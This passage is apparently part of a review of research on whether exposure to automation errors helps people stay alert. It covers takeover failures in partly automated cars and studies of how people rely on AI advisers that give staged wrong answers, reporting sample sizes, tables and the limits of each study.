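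In the first study, the car handled everything on the first four drives. In the second study, it reached five limits on every drive, such as a left turn across two lanes or heavy rain. Each time, a sound and a message told the driver to take over, and the automation switched off four seconds later.

Every driver experienced a silent failure about 19 minutes into the fifth drive. A construction barrier blocked the lane, with a 10 km/h speed limit sign 50 metres in front of it. The car reacted to neither, and the dashboard still showed the automation as active. At 30 km/h, a driver had nearly six seconds between passing the sign and hitting the barrier.

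| What drivers did at the barrier | No earlier limits (22 drivers) | Five announced limits on each drive (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Took over before the speed sign | 3 | 8 |
| Took over later, but with time to spare | 11 | 11 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| – of whom collided | 2 | 1 |

The drivers who had met announced limits reacted significantly faster (p = 0.039). They also had fewer near misses and collisions, four against eight, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 19% of the time. Only three people collided, so the study can't show whether practice prevents crashes.

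Practice with announced limits apparently also helped drivers with an unannounced one, so this lesson applied more broadly than the lessons in AutoCAMS. The researchers had thought that drivers whose car warned them every time it couldn't cope might instead reasonably conclude that it would always warn them, and stop watching for themselves.

The drivers who had met the automation's limits looked at the dashboard more, which the researchers count as better monitoring. But the takeover message appeared on the dashboard, and the dashboard showed nothing wrong during the silent failure, so a driver watching it for a warning would have been looking in the wrong place. These drivers also seemed to take fewer long glances away from the road, which is more likely to have helped, although the researchers didn't test that difference statistically.

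A more serious weakness of the comparison is that participants were not randomly assigned to experience the limits. The researchers recruited the two groups separately and ran the studies about half a year apart, so some other difference between the groups could explain a modest gap in reaction time.

Even if the limits caused the difference, it isn't clear how they helped. If the second group used the automation throughout, they took over at least 25 times by the end of the fifth drive, which gave them far more practice at taking the wheel as well as more evidence that the car could fail. Driving by hand now and then may also have kept them alert, as the ten minutes of manual monitoring did in the gauge experiments.

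People who encountered the car's limits trusted it less, but their trust fell less when the car failed silently. Their lower trust looks reasonable for a car that can't turn left at some junctions.

### What an uneventful month might do

The drivers in Munich who had encountered the system's limits were still encountering them on the day of the test, probably even minutes before the barrier. The experiment on takeover requests and Beggiato's simulator study also had no long trouble-free stretch between the lesson and the test. The drivers who did go through such a stretch, such as those on the test track and in the first Munich study, had not practised with failures.

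This is a bigger gap for driving than for process control. Owners may drive for months before the automation makes a dangerous mistake, and as the systems improve, owners will encounter fewer of the small failures that now keep them attentive.

Miller (2022), in *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation*, proposed an experiment that would test some of this. One group would train on an unfamiliar driver-assistance system in routine conditions only. The other would also meet extreme conditions, in virtual reality or a simulator, including false alarms and hazards that the system misses. About a month later, both groups would drive again in situations they had practised and in similar new ones. The paper reports no results.

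Testing drivers a month after training would show whether they had forgotten it, but it would reveal complacency only if they had spent that month using automation that worked. A better test would let trained and untrained drivers use partly automated cars for several weeks, then test both groups with a silent failure in a simulator.

Some of the evidence would have to come from real roads, because simulator results can be misleading. In one set of studies, drivers in a simulator responded more slowly to traffic conflicts with adaptive cruise control than without it, but drivers in a field test responded faster to a car cutting in when the system was on. Drivers on the road choose when to switch it on, and may do so when they are paying attention and traffic is easy. In a simulator the experimenter usually decides, so the same person may look more complacent there than in her own car.

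## Does it help people who take advice from AI systems?

People who get bad advice from an AI system at the start follow less of its bad advice later, at least for a few days. They also seem to use less of its good advice. The evidence comes mostly from online experiments with simulated advisers, and many of the researchers were studying first impressions rather than training.

An AI adviser answers a question, labels an image or recommends a choice, and leaves the decision to a person. In this field, over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines them. Over-reliance is a commission error. Under-reliance is the harmful kind of over-distrust, which the AutoCAMS researchers didn't report. An experiment has to measure both over-reliance and under-reliance.

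### Bidding for help after one, three or five errors

One recent experiment varied the number of errors people saw, which none of the AutoCAMS experiments did. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request. Participants guessed whether each attempt would succeed, earned ten cents for a correct guess, and then saw the result. The tool failed once, three times or five times, depending on the group.

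Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success earned them 50 cents. The software drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under these rules, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth.

| Errors in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of a try if the tool kept succeeding at the same rate |
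|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People who saw more errors bid less, and the difference was statistically significant at both steps. But the bids fell by only six cents, while the value of a try fell by 20 cents.

People had to write the new requests themselves, and doubts about their ability may explain part of the gap. If they expected their own requests to work 60% as often as the ones they had been shown, that would explain the 27-cent bid after one error, but they should then have bid 15 cents after five errors instead of 21.

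People seem to revise their opinion of an AI adviser in the right direction but not far enough. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Within each task, participants changed their estimates of its accuracy about half as much as they should have under Bayes' theorem, the formula for how far evidence should shift a belief. For example, if the evidence justified lowering an estimate from 80% to 70%, they would have lowered it to about 75%.

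Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, as Madhavan and colleagues' earlier findings suggested. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers suggest that people may tolerate strange errors if the pattern is easy to learn.

The experiment shows that people want less help from a tool after seeing it fail more often. It doesn't show whether they get better at spotting its failures, because participants never had to decide whether to accept a particular answer. No group saw ten perfect attempts, and the bidding came straight after the demonstrations.

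### A house-finding assistant that starts badly

An earlier experiment, *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021), measured what people did with right and wrong advice days after the first errors. On a website, 201 people looked for homes to rent in three sessions, two days apart, with two searches per session. The site listed 12 homes, only one of which met all the requirements, such as a maximum rent. Participants could go through the homes themselves or press a button for a suggestion, which they could check by opening the home's details. They earned a small bonus for finding the right home.

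Within a session, the assistant's suggestions were either both right or both wrong. The researchers randomly assigned people to eight groups of 24 to 26, one for each possible order of good and bad sessions. They published the share of each group that asked for a suggestion and the share of those who submitted it. These figures fit the following counts for the second session:

| First session | Second session | Searches | Asked for a suggestion | Submitted it |
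|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 96 | 52 | 4 (4% of searches) |
| Right | Wrong | 100 | 75 | 27 (27%) |
| Wrong | Right | 104 | 61 | 35 (34%) |
| Right | Right | 102 | 78 | 47 (46%) |

People who had received wrong suggestions two days earlier submitted a wrong suggestion in 4% of searches, compared with 27% for people who had received right ones. That gap is too large to be explained by chance, even allowing for each person having done two searches. The early errors may also have made people less likely to use good advice. They submitted a right suggestion in 34% of searches, compared with 46% for the other group, but chance could explain that difference.

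When people who had a bad start asked for suggestions, they submitted 57% of the right ones and 8% of the wrong ones, compared with 60% and 36% for people who had a good start. So the people who had a bad start seem to have been better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, and they missed out on good advice mainly because they asked for it less often. This comparison is weaker than the one in the table, because people who keep asking an assistant for suggestions after it has made errors may be unusually careful.

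In the first session, before anyone had experience with the assistant, people who asked for a suggestion and got a wrong one submitted it in 12 of 116 cases (10%). After a bad session the rate stayed about the same, and after a good session it more than tripled. The early errors seem to have kept people from becoming careless, though they probably didn't make them more careful than they had been at the start.

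Radiologists may become careless in the same way. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that is almost the reverse of failure practice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%.

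Every radiologist started with only correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop this caused. A second group that got two wrong suggestions among the first ten, with a clear correction after each, would have made it a test of failure practice.

### Errors that only experts notice

The participants in the housing experiment could check a suggestion by reading a list of details. Many people consult an AI adviser because they don't know the answer, so they may not recognise an error.

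Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) tested this in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* by having 111 people review 40 photographs of insects and spiders that a simulated AI system had labelled, 19 correctly and 21 wrongly. About half had studied entomology for at least a year, and the others knew little about it. Half of each group saw all the wrong labels first, and the other half saw them last. Everyone rated their trust in the system after every five photographs.

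The order affected only the people who knew about insects. Those who saw the errors first began with low trust and mostly kept it, even when every label was right. Eleven of the 27 said at the end that they didn't trust the system at all. Those who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared. The novices trusted the system whatever the order, and overestimated its accuracy.

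The novices saw 21 errors but seem to have learned almost nothing from them, most likely because nobody told them which labels were wrong. They resemble the people in the gauge experiments who overlooked the automation's misses. Failure practice with an AI adviser therefore has to show people the right answers, especially beginners. The experts' lasting distrust is less worrying than it looks, because a system that is wrong more than half the time deserves little trust.

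That experiment measured trust, not whether people acted on the labels. A follow-up, *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022), also measured errors. Participants checked whether cooks in videos were following kitchen rules, with the help of an AI tool that recognised actions and objects. People who saw the tool's weaknesses early made significantly fewer errors than people who saw its strengths early, because they relied more on themselves. They also underestimated what the tool could do. Nourani and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and others in which early errors reduced people's reliance on a system, while later errors reduced it only temporarily.

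In both the housing and cooking experiments, early errors by the adviser protected people from its later ones, and the results suggest that this was partly because people used the adviser less. Using it less is worthwhile if the adviser is often wrong or people do nearly as well without it, but not if the adviser is usually better than they are.

### Teaching people where the adviser fails

A trainer could avoid this drawback by teaching people which questions the adviser gets wrong, so that they use it for the rest. The best-known attempt is *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), in which 150 crowd workers could answer questions about Wikipedia passages themselves or let a simulated AI system answer. The system was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others.

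Fifty of the workers first practised on nine questions. After each one, they saw the right answer, the AI system's answer and advice on whether to rely on it. They then saw two related questions, one that the AI system should answer and one that the worker should, and wrote a rule such as "AI is bad at soccer". A second group of 50 practised with a simpler method of choosing and explaining examples. A third group had no practice.

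An algorithm chose the nine questions. It was based on the assumption that people decide about a new question by remembering similar ones, and fall back on their earlier opinion if nothing similar comes to mind. It picked the questions that would most improve the decisions of someone who learned this way.

The test had 15 questions, eight of which the AI system got wrong, and nobody received feedback. Workers scored up to 100 for how closely their answers matched the right ones:

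| | Practised on the nine questions | No practice |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| When they answered themselves | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| When they let the AI system answer | 50.7 | 57.8 |

On average, the practice made no difference to the final score. The trained workers did better on the questions they kept for themselves but worse on those they handed over to the AI system. The comparison put the trained workers at a disadvantage, though, because only the untrained workers could see the system's answer before deciding whether to use it.

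Of the 50 trained workers, 25 wrote rules that correctly described where the AI system failed, compared with 14 of 50 in the group with the simpler method. Those 25 scored 62.8 and the others 53.5. This may mean that the practice works when people draw the right lesson from it, or only that better readers write better rules. Even workers who had written the right rule often didn't follow it.

The effect of the training was also limited to the topics people had practised, as it was in AutoCAMS. On topics the nine questions hadn't covered, trained workers scored 71 and untrained workers 73, with a margin of error of more than ten points either way.

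Other researchers tried similar training for people who use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and it largely failed. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines why, and proposes judging the training by whether people can predict which questions the model will get wrong. Earlier experiments judged it by how often the person and the model together got the right answer.

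Measuring how well people predict an AI system's errors helps show where training fails, since people who can't predict errors have no way to avoid them. But this measure may make training look better than it is. Workers in Mozannar and colleagues' study often knew where their adviser failed and used it there anyway, much as some AutoCAMS students opened the right readings and still ordered the wrong repair.

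### When there is nothing to check against

Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule or a medicine may have nothing like the AutoCAMS readings to check the answer against, or may need more time to find a reliable source than the question seems worth. If she can't check an answer, practice with errors can only change how often she accepts answers overall, unless the errors follow a pattern she can learn.

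Errors that sound right make this harder. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* points out that generative AI explains its recommendations, and that a fluent explanation may make weak reasoning look credible. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the same concern about medical advice, but notes that the studies it reviewed had not tested it directly. If this concern is correct, crude staged errors would be poor preparation, because a trainee who learns to catch obviously absurd answers may come to think that she can recognise errors by their tone.

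Practice can also teach people the system's errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which people classified tissue samples with a biased AI system and later repeated its mistakes when they worked alone. AFIRA's false diagnoses carried little risk of this, because the repair failed and the alarm stayed on. An AI adviser's wrong answer may have no visible consequence, so a trainee who isn't told it was wrong could go on believing it.

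Warnings helped somewhat in Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiments, in which students classified tissue samples by colour with an AI system that made systematic errors. In the first experiment, with 175 students, those told that the system was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than those told that it was right 80% of the time. In the second, a general warning about errors and bias also helped. But in the third, students who used the AI system made more errors than students who worked without it, even after a warning.

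Vicente and Matute did not include a group that practised with errors, so their experiments don't show whether practice would have closed the rest of the gap.

A further problem is that people's opinion of an AI adviser carries over from one subject to the next. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, people whose estimate of the system's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate three to four points higher. If staged errors in grammar checking lowered someone's estimate by 30 points, she would start travel planning with an estimate about ten points lower, whether or not the system is any worse at that task. This effect is too weak to give much protection in other subjects.

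### Failures that change with the next release

AFIRA failed in the same way throughout each experiment, whereas developers regularly replace the model behind an AI adviser, and the new one may get different questions wrong. Mozannar and colleagues kept their AI system fixed for this reason, and noted that people's understanding of a system has to change whenever the system does.

Suppose an adviser covers ten topics, people ask about all of them equally often, and it is always wrong on two. A trained user checks its answers on those two and catches every error. Then a new release fixes one of them and introduces errors on another:

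| | Share of answers she checks | Share of errors she catches |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new release | 20% | 100% |
| One of the two weak topics has changed | 20% | 50% |
| Both weak topics have changed | 20% | 0% |
| Checking a random fifth of answers | 20% | 20% |

If both topics change, she would do better to ignore her training and check at random. Precise lessons about where an adviser fails help most while they are true, but they also go out of date fastest. A general habit of checking should last longer, though it takes more time for each error it catches.

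A trainer can at least check whether a lesson is out of date by giving the practice questions to the new model and seeing which ones it still gets wrong. This takes minutes if the right answers are on file. The check doesn't reveal the model's new errors, so she would also need fresh questions from the work that people do.

People may also dismiss a failure they practised with as a fault of the old version. In the housing experiment, trust rose when a good session followed a bad one, and rose again after another good session. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought the assistant was learning. This belief would often be reasonable with a real AI adviser, but it gives users a reason to stop checking once the errors they know about disappear.

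### What happens after months of good answers?

None of these experiments tested people after long use of a reliable adviser. The housing experiment came closest, with one session of good suggestions, covering two searches, between the early errors and a later session of bad suggestions. In that final session, people who had seen the early errors submitted wrong suggestions in two of 52 searches, compared with four of 50 for people who had received good suggestions in both earlier sessions.

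Six errors are too few to show whether any protection lasted. Participants had also improved at the task, finding the right home in 92% of all searches in the third session, up from 66% in the second, so there were few mistakes left for any protection to prevent.

The harm from a bad first session may have lasted longer than the benefit. Among people who got only correct suggestions in the last two sessions, those who had seen wrong ones in the first session submitted the correct suggestion in 22 of their 52 searches in the third, compared with 32 of 52 for those who had never seen a wrong one. This difference could be due to chance. Nearly everyone found the right home anyway, so people who ignored correct suggestions probably lost time more than accuracy.

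Ordinary use would be a much harder test of the protection. Someone who asks an AI adviser 20 questions a day, and gets a wrong answer to one in 100, gets one about every five days. If she notices one error in four, she goes nearly three weeks, and about 400 answers that seemed fine, between reminders that the adviser can be wrong. Checking a chatbot's answer can also take longer than asking the question, whereas checking in AutoCAMS takes only a few clicks, so she has a reason to stop checking.
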